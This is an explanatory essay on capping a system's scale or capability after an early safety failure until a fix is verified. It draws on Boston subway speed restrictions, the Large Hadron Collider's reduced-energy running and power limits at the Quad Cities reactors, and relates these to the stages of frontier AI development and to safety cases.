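# Limiting an AI system's scale or capability after an early safety failure until the fix is verified

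## What it means to cap a system after a failure

A cap is a temporary upper limit on a system's scale, capability, access or use, which an operator or regulator sets after a failure and lifts on a stated condition. It closely resembles what engineers call derating, which means running equipment below its rated load to spare a known weakness. Much like the owner of a faulty machine, an AI developer whose model fails early in its life can carry on, stop, or continue at a reduced level until someone has shown that the fix works. Railways routinely choose the third option, and one slow curve in Boston illustrates every part of it.

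### A speed limit on a worn curve

The Tufts Curve is a bend in a tunnel on Boston's Orange Line subway, between the Tufts Medical Center and Back Bay stations. Its rails are fastened directly to concrete with rubber-encased steel fasteners called Cologne eggs, which deaden noise but make repairs harder. Starting in 2019, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) limited trains on the curve to 10 mph, according to its *Tufts Curve and Speed Restrictions*.

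The *trigger* is the failure or finding that brings a cap into force. Here it was worn and defective track. Federal inspectors who looked at the curve in 2022 found that some of the metal rods holding the rails at the right spacing had begun to corrode, according to *Special Directive No. 22-4* (2022), an order from the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which oversees the safety of US transit systems. The *cap* was the 10 mph limit.

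The *fix* is the change meant to remove the cause of the failure or block its effects. The MBTA closed the whole Orange Line from 19 August to 18 September 2022, and crews replaced the worn rail and many of the fasteners on the curve. The limit then rose to 18 mph and stayed there. Poftak (2022), at that time the MBTA's general manager, explained in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that the lower speed would protect the new fasteners from early wear, and that trains could not run at 25 mph until crews had installed more of them. (On most of the northbound side 18 mph was the ordinary line speed anyway, because of a downslope.)

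*Verification* means gathering evidence that the fix works under the conditions the system will return to. Federal inspectors visited the curve in October 2022, in April 2023 and again on 21 June 2023. Between visits, officials reviewed the MBTA's repair reports, a map of the replaced fasteners and a memorandum on lifting the restriction. Such checks can show that a repair was not enough, as happened at a bridge north of Assembly station on the same line. The MBTA finished the planned work there during the closure, inspected it, decided that the track needed more, and left the limit at 25 mph.

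The last element is the *release criterion*, what the operator must show before anyone raises or removes the cap. For the Tufts Curve, the federal order required the MBTA to correct the defects in both directions, and a five-item action plan spelled out how. FTA (2023) closed the plan on 17 July 2023 after reviewing the records and confirming the work on site. It also said it would keep monitoring the curve, where the MBTA planned quarterly inspections of rail wear and fastener bolt tightness. Network Rail, which owns and runs Britain's railway infrastructure, treats release as a separate task. Its engineering standard *Inspection for Raising/Removing Speed Restrictions and Inspecting the Line After Track Maintenance* (2010) covers the inspection that comes before a speed restriction is raised or removed.

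A system can be capped because evidence of its safety is missing, even without an accident or a known defect. In March 2023 state regulators asked the MBTA for proof that it had dealt with the faults found by a vehicle that measures track geometry. The paperwork was so poor that the MBTA slowed every subway line to between 10 and 25 mph. Engineers then inspected the track, and by the next day they had verified enough to lift the blanket limit on three lines, though local restrictions still covered 31.9% of the heavy-rail track, according to MBTA's *Final Report #FY23-SR01* (2023). The other two lines followed within eleven days. Nobody had to lay new rail to end the blanket limit. The MBTA had lacked knowledge of the track's condition, so the inspection was both the fix and the verification.

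### Stops, rollbacks and thresholds

A full stop takes operation to zero. US railway law separates the decision to stop from the choice of a speed limit. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's rule *Defective rails* (2014), a qualified person must first decide whether track with a listed defect may stay in use. If it may, trains still cannot cross until crews have repaired the rail or begun a prescribed interim measure, which is often a speed limit. An operator can also alternate between a cap and a stop, as the MBTA did when it ran slow trains for three years, none for a month, and then slow trains again. A stop removes the risk of operation for as long as it lasts, but it also removes the service and any chance to learn from the system in operation, whereas a cap keeps some of the risk, the service and the chance to learn.

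A rollback replaces the faulty version of a system with an earlier one. Software developers can do this if they have kept the old version, but a railway cannot usefully put its old rails back. Rollback protects people only if the newer version introduced the fault. If the older version had the same weakness and nobody had noticed, the restored system is just as dangerous, and the operator trusts it more.

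A threshold is set before anything has failed. US rules sort track into classes by condition and give each class a top speed. CustomsMobile's *Classes of track*, which reproduces the rules, lists a passenger train limit of 60 mph on Class 3 track and 80 mph on Class 4. AI developers set comparable thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing the risks of their models. In these frameworks, a *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer (or, in some places, the law) requires stronger safeguards. A cap differs from a threshold in that it responds to a failure rather than to what a system can do. Rules written in advance can still prescribe a cap. For example, a stretch of track that fails the requirements of its class drops to a lower class, for which the rules already set a lower speed limit.

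### What a cap can buy

The most obvious gain is less harm if the fault comes back. The expected harm over some period is roughly a product:

expected harm = amount of use × hazard rate × harm per failure

The *hazard rate* is the chance of a serious failure per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a run. A cap helps if it lowers at least one of the three terms without raising another. Halving the number of trains over a bad rail halves the amount of use, but leaves each remaining train just as likely to derail. Lowering the speed can reduce the other two terms. Slower trains put smaller forces on the track, which is why, according to Network Rail's *Speed restrictions*, trains can pass slowly over a broken rail that crews have temporarily clamped. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a train that derails at 10 mph has one sixteenth of the energy it would have at 40 mph.

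A cap works only if the capped quantity drives the hazard, and it may not. Freight cars on track with staggered joints rock from side to side, and at a certain speed they meet the joints at their natural rocking frequency. In extreme conditions the wheels lift and the car derails, according to Interface Journal, a railway engineering publication. A speed limit that slowed trains from above that speed to exactly that speed would make derailment more likely. Lifting a cap can also bring failures that even a perfect repair of the original fault would not prevent. Liu (2011) points out that upgrading freight track is likely to prevent some derailments caused by the track, but that the higher speeds it allows may increase certain equipment failures.

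People also have to obey the cap. Britain's rail accident investigators, RAIB, found that in August 2020 a passenger train in Wiltshire, England, ran at about 117 mph over a stretch with an emergency limit of 20 mph, though nobody was hurt.

A cap also gives people time to find the cause of a failure. After a landslip on Britain's West Coast main line, trains ran at 20 mph over emergency repairs while engineers continued to assess whether the ground was stable, according to Network Rail's *Successful emergency landslip repairs reopen West Coast main line a day early*. The delay helps only if someone uses it and the fault doesn't get worse unnoticed in the meantime. At Boston's MBTA, speed restrictions meant to last until the track was repaired became a substitute for repairing it. By 2022 they covered 9.6% of its heavy-rail track, and FTA concluded that management "accepts an unsustainable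 level of speed restrictions due to deferred maintenance". Maintenance crews had at most two and a half hours on the track each night, enough to replace perhaps 6 to 12 ties. FTA also warned that restricted track could keep deteriorating without anyone noticing.

The speed restrictions delayed riders. MassDOT's *Governor Healey, Lieutenant Governor Driscoll, GM Eng Celebrate Removal of Slow Zones* (2024) estimates that removing more than 220 of them, which the MBTA finished doing at the end of 2024, saved riders 2.4 million minutes of travel every weekday, worth about $950,000 a day. This is the state's own estimate, from a press release praising the programme, but it gives an idea of the scale of the delays.

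One remedy for drift is a cap that tightens when the fix is late. FRA's *Track Safety Standards; Improving Rail Integrity* (2014) applies this to cracks that weaken between 5% and 25% of the cross-section of a rail's head. On the faster classes of track, trains must normally keep to 30 mph until crews bolt joint bars, which are like steel splints, across the crack. The limit then rises to 50 mph or the track's ordinary limit, whichever is lower. If ten days pass without joint bars, the limit falls to 10 mph, which gives the track's owner a reason not to delay the work.

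The remaining benefit of a cap is that people can see how the fix performs in operation while less is at stake. Trains that run slowly over a repair put it under some load, and inspectors can see how it holds. Sometimes the slow running also completes the repair. The stones under newly laid track need to settle, and Network Rail has generally limited trains to 50 mph for about a week while they do.

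Evidence gathered under a cap is useful only if the fault could appear at the reduced level. Months of running trains at 18 mph show a good deal about how a fastener wears at that speed, but less about how it will behave at 25 mph. A lower cap therefore reduces the harm if the fault recurs, but it also makes a period without failures weaker evidence about full operation. Raising the cap in steps is a compromise. On the southbound track near Sullivan station, the MBTA planned to raise speeds from 10 mph to 25 and then to 40 as crews finished successive pieces of work, so trains would run at each new speed on track that had already carried them at a lower one.

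Operators can also gather the evidence before they reopen. Network Rail's engineers now use machines that vibrate the stones into place, imitating weeks of passing trains in about eight hours, and they check the quality of the installation as they go. In December 2018 the line at Milton Keynes reopened at 125 mph straight after such work, according to Network Rail's *How we’re improving journeys through fewer speed restrictions* (2019). A cap adds little when a test on closed track can substitute for real traffic this well.

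### Where a limit could go in the life of an AI model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest existing level of ability. It passes through several stages, and its developer could set a limit at any of them.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. In *pretraining*, the developer tunes those values on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, until the network predicts text well. The size of a pretraining run is usually measured by its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on the training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an example model with a trillion adjustable values and a training compute of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could limit the size of a pretraining run or delay the next one.

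The next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a program, and training adjusts it towards what scored well. The scores may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the repaired program runs. In many of these tasks the model can use tools to run commands or browse the web, so it can cause problems outside the task long before release. At this stage the developer could restrict the length of training, the kinds of task, or the model's tools and network connections.

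*Internal use* begins when the developer's own staff start using the model, often to write code and run experiments. The developer can limit how many copies run at once, which files and systems those copies can access, and which actions they can take without a person's approval.

*Release* gives outsiders access to the model. They usually use it through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can then restrict who gets access, how much they use the model and what it will do for them, and can change those restrictions later. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, which are its adjustable values, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and a later cap won't affect those copies.

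The stages overlap in practice, since staff may use an early version while training continues, and a released model may go back for more RL. A cap also has different effects at different stages. Limiting access to a finished model leaves its abilities intact but lets fewer people or programs use them, much as a railway speed limit changes how trains use the track without changing the track itself. Limiting further training restricts how the model can develop, but doesn't affect what it can already do. Which limit fits depends, as with trains, on what caused the hazard in that failure.

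### The safety case

Someone has to interpret the test results and decide whether the capped system may return to full operation. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use a document called a *safety case* for such decisions. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer writes it, and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it before it goes to the decision-maker. The system is presumed unsafe unless the argument is persuasive.

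A safety case has four components. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, preferably as a number. In the paper's example, a yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable if it is one in ten million or higher. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case applies. In the paper's example, the scope includes an expiry clause that requires a new safety case if further training exceeds 10% of the pretraining compute.

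A safety case demands more than a list of completed repairs because it focuses on outcomes. The federal letter on the Tufts Curve closed the matter because the MBTA had carried out its five action items and inspectors had confirmed the work. A safety case would also have had to argue that a curve with those repairs is safe at the restored speed. That extra step may be short for rail, since engineers know well what track in good condition can bear. For an AI model it can take most of the effort, because a developer may apply a fix exactly as planned and still not know whether the behaviour has gone.

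A cap narrows the claim that a safety case must support. Showing that a system is safe enough under a tight limit takes less evidence than showing that it is safe enough without one. Each time the operator raises the cap, the claim broadens and the old argument no longer covers it.

Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because a sound one is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues report this objection and concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners think it does. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, but that argument may no longer hold for a model that has just done some harm. The developer then has to show that its safeguards hold, or that the model will not use the abilities it has. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably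 for systems with much more dangerous abilities.

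## The Large Hadron Collider at half energy, 2008 to 2015

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel near Geneva. It belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and collides two beams of protons traveling in opposite directions. Its designers intended each beam to reach 7 TeV. (One TeV, or teraelectronvolt, is the energy a proton gains when a trillion volts accelerate it.) In September 2008, nine days after the first beams, a bad electrical joint badly damaged part of the machine. CERN repaired the damage and ran the collider at half its design energy in 2010 and 2011, then at slightly more in 2012. It dealt with the remaining weakness in the other joints only after those runs.

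### One joint and 53 magnets

Magnets with superconducting coils bend the protons around the ring. The coils carry current without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them close to absolute zero. The ring has eight sectors, each about 3.3 km long. In each sector, 154 bending magnets, called dipoles, form a single circuit, so the same current flows through all of them. Before the first beams, engineers had prepared seven sectors for 5 TeV but sector 3-4 for only 4 TeV, according to Evans's *LHC Status Report* (2008). On 19 September, they were raising the current in sector 3-4 to the level needed for 5 TeV.

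CERN (2008) published the sequence of events four weeks later. At about 9,000 amperes, a joint between two magnets developed electrical resistance. The power supply could not keep raising the current and shut off, and a switch sent the current through large resistors to drain the circuit. All of this worked as designed, but draining a sector takes minutes, and within one second an electric arc had burned through the wall of the helium vessel.

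Helium then poured into the vacuum jacket that insulates the magnets. Relief valves opened but could not release the gas fast enough. The pressure tore some magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor and pulled others off their internal supports. Soot from the arc spread along the beam pipes, but nobody was in danger.

CERN took some time to grasp the extent of the damage. The day after the failure, CERN (2008) expected the collider to be stopped for at least two months. In October it thought up to 29 magnets would need repair, and Physics World reported that the collider could restart in 2009 at the full 7 TeV. By December the number of magnets being removed from the tunnel had reached 53, according to CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), though some needed little more than cleaning.

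The arc had destroyed the joint, so nobody could establish exactly what was wrong with it. Engineers produced similar defects in the laboratory, but only by seriously violating the assembly procedure. CERN's fix therefore addressed both the cause and the consequences. A new monitoring system, with some 2,000 electronic crates and 160 km of cable, would detect abnormal resistance in any joint. More and larger relief valves would eventually increase the area through which helium could escape to 40 times the original. Some of those valves needed new holes in the magnets' casings, which crews could cut only in sectors that had warmed up, so this work would take years.

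### The weakness that set the limit

In each of the roughly 10,000 high-current joints, a superconducting cable normally carries the current. If the cable warms up and stops superconducting, an event known as a *quench*, the copper around it, called the stabiliser, carries the current instead. Quenches are routine in such machines, and a sound joint survives them.

A joint may not survive a quench if the cable is poorly bonded to the copper and the copper has a gap at the same place. The current then has to pass through a short length of resistive cable, which heats up and can burn through before the circuit has drained. No protection system can react in time, so the only defence is to keep the current low enough. CERN's *Chamonix 2011 Workshop on LHC Performance* (2011), the proceedings of an annual meeting at which CERN's engineers proposed how to run the machine, makes this argument for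 the cap.

The new monitoring system could not find this defect. In normal running, a bad superconducting connection can be detected by its resistance. The joint that failed in 2008 had a resistance of about 300 billionths of an ohm, compared with 0.3 billionths for the good joint described in *Minimum requirements for the 13 kA splices for 7 TeV operation* (Verweij, 2010). Bad copper is harmless, and the monitors cannot detect it, until the cable quenches and the current has to flow through the copper. Engineers therefore had to test for it separately.

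CERN lowered the planned energy as it learned more about the joints. In February 2009 a workshop recommended restarting at 5 TeV, according to CERN (2009). By August the tests on the copper were complete, and crews had repaired many of the worst joints. Others still had too much resistance for full energy, according to CERN's *LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run* (2009), so the collider would start at 3.5 TeV and later move towards 5. James Gillies, CERN's press officer, told Science News (2009) that the choice was a compromise between avoiding more damage and reaching energies high enough for the physics.

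CERN soon dropped the intermediate increase in energy. Myers (2010), its director for accelerators, described a choice between several short shutdowns, each allowing slightly more energy, and one long run followed by one long shutdown. CERN chose the long run because it gave engineers time to prepare the repair and physicists 18 to 24 months of data.

### What halving the energy does

A proton with twice the energy needs twice the magnetic field to keep it on the same path, and twice the field needs about twice the current. The dipoles carry roughly 12,000 amperes at 7 TeV and 6,000 at 3.5 TeV. The energy stored in a magnet circuit is

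stored energy = ½ × L × I²

where I is the current and L is the inductance, a property of the coils that stays practically the same at both energies. For each henry of inductance (the unit of L), the circuit stores 72 million joules at 12,000 amperes and 18 million at 6,000. Half the beam energy therefore leaves a quarter of the stored energy. Compared with the 9,000 amperes at which the joint failed, it leaves 44%.

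The lower current also let engineers drain the circuit faster. Larger resistors shorten the discharge but raise the voltage across the circuit, which has a safe maximum. At half the current, engineers could double the resistance without exceeding the original voltage. That cut the time constant, the time in which the current falls to about 37% of its starting value, from 104 seconds to 52. For a starting current I, the heat released in a joint of fixed resistance R is ½ × R × I² × (time constant), so halving both the current and the time constant reduces the heat to one eighth. The actual reduction is larger, since copper becomes more resistive as it warms.

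*Update on calculations of max. excess resistance allowed* (Verweij, 2011) describes two layers of protection for the machine at 3.5 TeV. A quench in a magnet was very unlikely to spread to a joint, and if it did, the joint was very unlikely to burn through. Above 3.5 TeV the current was large enough to burn a defective joint, so safety would depend on keeping the joints from quenching.

The cap also kept the energy low enough for the unfinished fix to contain any new accident. CERN's engineers calculated that the relief valves and anchors already in place would stop mechanical damage from spreading to neighbouring parts of a sector at up to 5 TeV, but they could not yet count on that at full energy.

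### Why CERN refused to go higher in 2011

By January 2011 the collider had run well for a year, and running at 4 TeV was the obvious next step. For the workshop, Verweij estimated the chance that a single magnet quench would burn through a joint. The LHC had about 20 quenches at high current in 2010, so the last column shows his estimates multiplied by 20.

| Energy per beam | Time constant of discharge | Chance of burn-through per quench | Chance per year with 20 quenches |
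|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 TeV | 50 seconds | 0.0026% | 0.05% |
| 4 TeV | 50 seconds | 0.013% | 0.26% |
| 4 TeV | 68 seconds | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| 4.5 TeV | 68 seconds | 0.19% | 3.8% |

Raising the energy from 3.5 to 4 TeV, an increase of one seventh, multiplies the risk by five even with the faster discharge. Raising it to 4.5 TeV multiplies the risk by more than 70, partly because the electronics that detect quenches would have needed the slower discharge above 4 TeV.

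Another speaker, Koratzinos, proposed accepting a 0.1% chance of an accident and calculating how many quenches the machine could have before reaching it. The limit is about 38 quenches at 3.5 TeV and 7 at 4 TeV, based on Verweij's figures. Nobody knew how many quenches would occur in 2011, and according to Alemany, that uncertainty was one of the main reasons for staying at 3.5 TeV.

Myers proposed keeping the beam energy unchanged. In CERN's *Chamonix 2011 Proposals for Decisions* (2011), he wrote that another accident was unlikely but would have a high impact, with 8 to 12 months of repairs and severe damage to CERN's reputation. Management agreed, and CERN's *Outcome of Chamonix, MAC, Directorate* (2011) concluded that a gain of about 30% more collisions did not justify the risk.

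Lost running time alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Going from 3.5 to 4 TeV added about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a stop lasting up to a year. The expected loss was less than one day of running, while the expected gain was equivalent to several weeks. If CERN had trusted the estimates and cared only about data, it should have raised the energy.

There were reasons not to trust the estimates. Engineers had accurately measured the copper in only 134 of the 10,000 joints, and Koratzinos thought the sample was probably biased. The estimates relied on a curve fitted to the 23 worst of those joints, which came from five of the eight sectors. Nobody had checked whether the copper connections were deteriorating. Participants also pointed out that the beam disposal system was expected to fail catastrophically no more than once in 10,000 years. Even on the optimistic figures,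 the joints would fail about once in 400 years at 4 TeV.

The engineers could also replace some of the guesswork with measurements. In a test they called the thermal amplifier, they would warm a sector just enough to stop it superconducting and send short pulses of about 3,000 amperes through the copper. Bad joints would heat up, which would let the engineers identify them. Diodes would steer the current around the magnets, so the circuit would store very little energy. At worst, the test would destroy a joint and force a local repair. A trial on a deliberately damaged joint had already matched the simulations.

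### Four TeV, the Higgs boson and the repair

The energy rose to 4 TeV per beam in 2012. CERN's *LHC to run at 4 TeV per beam in 2012* (2012) quotes Myers as saying that in 2010 CERN had picked "the lowest safe beam energy consistent with the physics we wanted to do", and reports his view that two years of operation and many new measurements now justified a small increase. Siemko's *Beam Energy* (2012) presented evidence for this, including the number of quenches in 2011 and dedicated tests of how quenches spread, and proposed the highest energy that stayed within a risk level fixed in advance. An external advisory committee reported before CERN announced the decision.

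The LHC was very productive under the energy cap. By early 2012 its two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, had seen hints of the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. In July 2012 they announced its discovery, made while the LHC was running at little more than half its design energy.

The lower energy hindered the search for the Higgs only modestly, and more collisions could make up for it. The 2011 workshop estimated that six units of data at 3.5 TeV per beam would give the experiments the same sensitivity to the Higgs as five units at 4 TeV. CERN raised the collision rate so much that, by April 2012, the experiments had received as much data in a few weeks as in about 12 weeks of the previous year, according to Nikhef's *LHC reaches record collision rate at 4TeV per beam* (2012). The cap hindered searches for much heavier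 particles more, because the collider produces these far less often at low energy and cannot produce them at all above a certain mass.

The cap also made it easier to put off the repair. CERN postponed the long shutdown from 2012 to 2013, mainly to collect more data. Unlike the slow zones on Boston's subway, though, the delay had a fixed end, and the engineers used the extra time. They needed the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff for the underground work on the joints, and in early 2011 they had identified only two thirds of them.

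In 2013 and 2014 crews opened the connections between the magnets and reinforced the joints with extra copper, which gave the current another path during a quench. The collider returned in 2015 at 6.5 TeV. The reason for stopping short of 7 TeV was now the number of quenches needed to reach it. Magnets that have been idle often quench several times before they hold their full field again, and CERN's *4th report from the LHC performance workshop* (2012) had predicted that reaching 7 TeV would take a large number of these "retraining" quenches. The failure had left the LHC without beam for about 14 months, and the collider reached nearly full energy more than five years later than CERN had hoped in October 2008.

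### Why a cap suited this machine

CERN never learned how the original joint came to be defective, but it knew that such joints fail because current heats them. Engineers could calculate the current at which a given defect becomes dangerous and check the result in a laboratory. They could also set the beam energy to any value within a range. Near 3.5 TeV, the risk rose steeply with energy, while the rate of Higgs production rose by only about 20% for the step to 4 TeV, so staying at the lower energy made the machine much safer with little loss of Higgs production. If the risk had risen slowly and Higgs production steeply, the same cap would have sacrificed much more production for little added safety.

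The defect could also be measured, at least in principle, which affected what CERN had to learn from running under the cap. CERN learned from two years at 3.5 TeV how often magnets quenched, which helped it choose the next energy. It learned little about whether the weakest joints could survive a quench at 7 TeV, and it did not treat the absence of another accident as proof that they could. It raised the energy by half a TeV and then repaired the joints.

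CERN made the decision under some pressure from competition, because the Tevatron, an accelerator at Fermilab near Chicago, was also looking for the Higgs. But the Tevatron ran at only about 1 TeV per beam, and Symmetry's *CERN's new LHC plan* (2010) explained that the LHC's planned run at 3.5 TeV would yield enough data for its experiments to compete. CERN could halve the LHC's energy and still have the most powerful collider in the world. If the Tevatron had been able to reach 5 TeV, people inside CERN would have found it much harder to argue for waiting.

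A second accident would also have harmed mostly CERN and the physicists who used the collider, so the people choosing its energy had a strong reason to be careful. A nuclear reactor held at reduced power, by contrast, exposes neighbours who have no say in its power level.

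## Nuclear reactors held at reduced power: Quad Cities and San Onofre

In December 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US reactors, allowed Exelon to raise the heat output of each of its two reactors at Quad Cities, in Cordova, Illinois, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts, an increase (or "uprate") of 17.8%. Over the next four years, parts of both reactors repeatedly cracked or wore out at the higher power. Exelon kept returning to 2,511 megawatts, repairing the damage and raising the power again, until engineers traced the trouble to sound waves in the steam pipes. At San Onofre, in California, the owner of a damaged reactor proposed to restart it at 70% power, and opponents argued that even this lower level required a change to the plant's licence.

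### Cracks, repairs and more cracks

The reactors at Quad Cities boil water in the reactor vessel and send the steam directly to a turbine. The steam dryer, a steel assembly of hoods and vanes at the top of the vessel, removes droplets from the steam. The dryer has no safety function, but a fragment could travel down a steam pipe and jam a valve needed for safety. Operators can't see the dryer while the reactor is running, so they measure the moisture in the steam, and a rise suggests that the dryer has cracked.

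Unit 2 started running at the higher power in March 2002, with steam moisture of about 0.03%. In June the moisture rose to 0.30% and then to 0.74%, and Exelon cut the power to its old level. That lowered the moisture but did not repair the dryer. Three weeks later, pieces of the dryer disturbed the flow in the main steam pipes and Exelon shut the reactor down, according to the NRC's *Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2 NRC Special Inspection Report 50-265/03-11* (2003).

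A steel cover plate a quarter of an inch thick had broken from metal fatigue, the gradual cracking caused by repeated small bends. A plate has natural frequencies at which it vibrates easily, and pressure waves in the steam were pushing this one about 180 times a second, close to one of those frequencies. Exelon fitted a plate twice as thick, which had a different natural frequency, and returned the reactor to the higher power twelve days after the shutdown.

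The moisture stayed low for almost nine months, then began to rise in spring 2003. On 10 May Exelon's engineers decided to return the reactor to 2,511 megawatts if moisture exceeded 0.35%. Moisture reached 0.41% on 28 May, and operators cut the power the same day. When Exelon shut the reactor down two weeks later, inspectors found a crack about nine feet long in one of the dryer's outer hoods. The part that Exelon had repaired in 2002 had no cracks.

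NRC inspectors found that the 2002 analysis had covered only the area around the broken plate. General Electric (GE), which designed the reactors, had not studied in detail how the pressure waves might affect the rest of the dryer. Exelon's engineers also disagreed about the new damage. Those at the plant assumed that the old failure was recurring and that the thicker plate made large fragments unlikely, but those at headquarters suspected a new kind of failure that could release large fragments. Exelon approved continued operation before they had resolved the disagreement.

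The second repair was more thorough. Crews replaced damaged parts of the hood with steel one inch thick and welded on stiffening gussets. Engineers now blamed pressure changes below 50 cycles a second, so they raised the hood's natural frequency from 24 to 67 cycles a second, well away from those changes and from the earlier waves at about 180. The calculated peak stress in the hood fell from about 16,700 to 1,150 pounds per square inch. Engineers multiplied the lower figure by eight to allow for vibration and for weak points where thick plates met thin ones. The resulting 9,200 was still below the steel's endurance limit, the stress below which it should survive almost any number of cycles.

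NRC inspectors judged the repair adequate for at least the rest of the fuel cycle. Exelon restarted the reactor on 28 June 2003, although the final analysis of the cause was about four weeks away. In early 2004, after about eight months at the higher power, an inspection during refuelling found new cracks in the dryer. Some were at the gussets Exelon had added in 2003, according to the NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon on Quad Cities Unit 2* (2004).

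By then Unit 1 had failed too. In autumn 2003 the moisture in its steam rose, Exelon cut the power to the old level, and inspectors found a hole of about 6.5 by 9 inches in the dryer, according to *NRC Information Notice 2002-26, Supplement 2* (2004). Exelon could not find the missing metal, concluded that it had probably settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel, and restarted the reactor on 29 November.

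### Why the repairs treated the symptom

Each repair strengthened the broken part or changed its natural frequency, but the steam kept pushing on the dryer just as hard, and other parts cracked. Stiffening one part can even contribute to cracks elsewhere, because stress concentrates where a stiff part meets a flexible one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, argued in *Snap, Crackle, Pop* (2004) that the 2002 failure had taught the industry only "how to band-aid that problem, not how to prevent it".

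Something particular to Quad Cities made the same increase in power much more destructive there than at the two similar reactors of Exelon's Dresden station in Illinois. One Dresden reactor ran for about 700 days at its uprated power with only minor dryer cracks. Exelon's *Commitments and Information Related to Extended Power Uprate* (2004) reports that the pressure loads on the Dresden dryers were about half those at Quad Cities Unit 1.

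NRC staff raised ten concerns in March 2004 about how Exelon was assessing the dryer. One was that Exelon had worked backwards from the cracks to a load large enough to cause them. The real load could have been larger. Exelon also planned to measure pressure in the steam pipes but not to collect data from the dryer itself. NRC staff concluded that the company still relied "primarily on questionable analyses".

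In April 2004 Exelon formally committed to cap both reactors at 2,511 megawatts until it had shown that the higher power was acceptable. It could exceed the cap for up to 72 hours on each reactor to collect data. Under the plan for Unit 2, operators would run the reactor at the old full power for at least 24 hours to record a baseline, then raise the power in steps and hold it near the maximum for at least five hours.

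Exelon also planned to test its explanation against past operation. Its computer model of the dryer had to predict no unusual cracks at the old power level, as well as the cracks that had appeared at the new one. This test is much harder than explaining only the latest crack, and MPR Associates, an outside reviewer, warned that the uncertainties might make it impossible to pass.

The reactors stayed at the old power until mid-2005, while Exelon bought new dryers. After installing them, Exelon returned both reactors to the higher power that summer, though it had still not removed the source of the pressure waves.

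### A safety valve that passed the wrong test

The vibration also damaged safety equipment. Each reactor has four electromatic relief valves, which stop the pressure in the vessel from rising too far. They can also release steam quickly in an emergency so that low-pressure pumps can get cooling water in. Exelon found one of the valves badly worn in Unit 1 in November 2003 and designed tougher parts. Engineers then tested the new parts on a shaker table for about 20 hours, which they treated as equivalent to 12 months of operation. The parts showed little wear, so Exelon concluded that they would last a full 24-month fuel cycle.

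In Unit 2 some of them were severely worn after about six. Workers discovered this on 30 December 2005, when they entered the reactor's containment to trace an electrical fault. *NRC Special Inspection Report 05000254/2006009; 05000265/2006009* (2006) called the discovery "fortuitous" because the valves would otherwise probably have kept deteriorating and might have failed or opened by accident.

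NRC inspectors explained why the test had missed the problem. The table shook the parts in one direction, but in the plant they moved in three directions. For the endurance test, engineers had removed the valve and mounted only the mechanism that opens it, so they could not see how the valve and the mechanism affected each other. They had also used the wear on a single component to estimate how much time in the plant the time on the table represented, without checking that the estimate held for other components.

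Exelon cut the power of both reactors to the old level again and fitted rebuilt mechanisms in Unit 2. After about two weeks at that level, one of the rebuilt valves failed when operators tested it. The inspectors thought a newly specified tightness for one of its bolts had made the problem worse. Capping power at the old level relied on the equipment being as sound as it had been before the uprate, which was no longer true after the faulty repair.

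Exelon's investigators counted about 36 failures of these valves between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, before the uprate, and linked 24 of them to vibration. But the NRC's inspectors attributed the damage of 2003 and 2005 to the stronger vibration that came with the uprate. NRC (2006) rated the failure to keep the valves working as having low to moderate safety significance.

### Finding the source of the sound

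In March 2006 an inspection found a branching crack about six feet long in Unit 2's new dryer. It was partly caused by an accident during installation in May 2005, when crews caught the dryer on supports inside the reactor vessel while lifting it out to correct a poor fit. The impact bent and weakened the metal. Exelon's *Q2R18 Concerns Related to Steam Dryer* (2006) concluded that normal vibration then spread the crack, but would not have started one without the accident.

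Exelon had examined the bent metal in 2005 and allowed the new dryer to run for one cycle. Exelon's *Quad Cities Unit 2 (QC2) Dryer Update* (2006) acknowledged that the calculated stress was extremely low partly because the computer model left out a notch in the dryer's base ring.

But the new dryer carried pressure sensors, and their readings helped engineers find the source of the waves. The source was the short pipes that connect the relief and safety valves to the main steam pipes, according to *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification*, a conference paper from Exelon's engineering department. When a valve is closed, its pipe is a dead end. Steam rushing past the opening forms swirls, which can make the steam inside the pipe resonate, much as blowing across a bottle makes a note.

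Two simple relations explain why a modest increase in power could do so much harm:

rate at which swirls form ≈ S × U / d

resonant frequency of the closed pipe ≈ c / (4 × L)

U is the speed of the passing steam, d is the width of the opening, and S is a number that depends on the shape of the junction. In the second relation, c is the speed of sound in steam and L is the length of the closed pipe. An uprate of 18% raises U, and with it the rate of the swirls, by roughly 18%, but hardly changes the resonant frequency. If the swirls used to form slightly too slowly to excite the pipe, the faster steam can bring the two frequencies together, and the sound grows sharply. Small differences in pipe layout also change the result, which may be why Dresden was less affected.

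In 2006 Exelon attached extra lengths of pipe, called acoustic side branches, to the valve pipes. The branches changed the resonance and absorbed some of the sound. Measurements in the plant then showed that vibration loads at the full uprated power were lower than they had been at the original power. By reducing the force, this fix protected the dryer, valves and pipes, including parts that nobody had yet found to be weak.

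### The proposal to run San Onofre at 70% power

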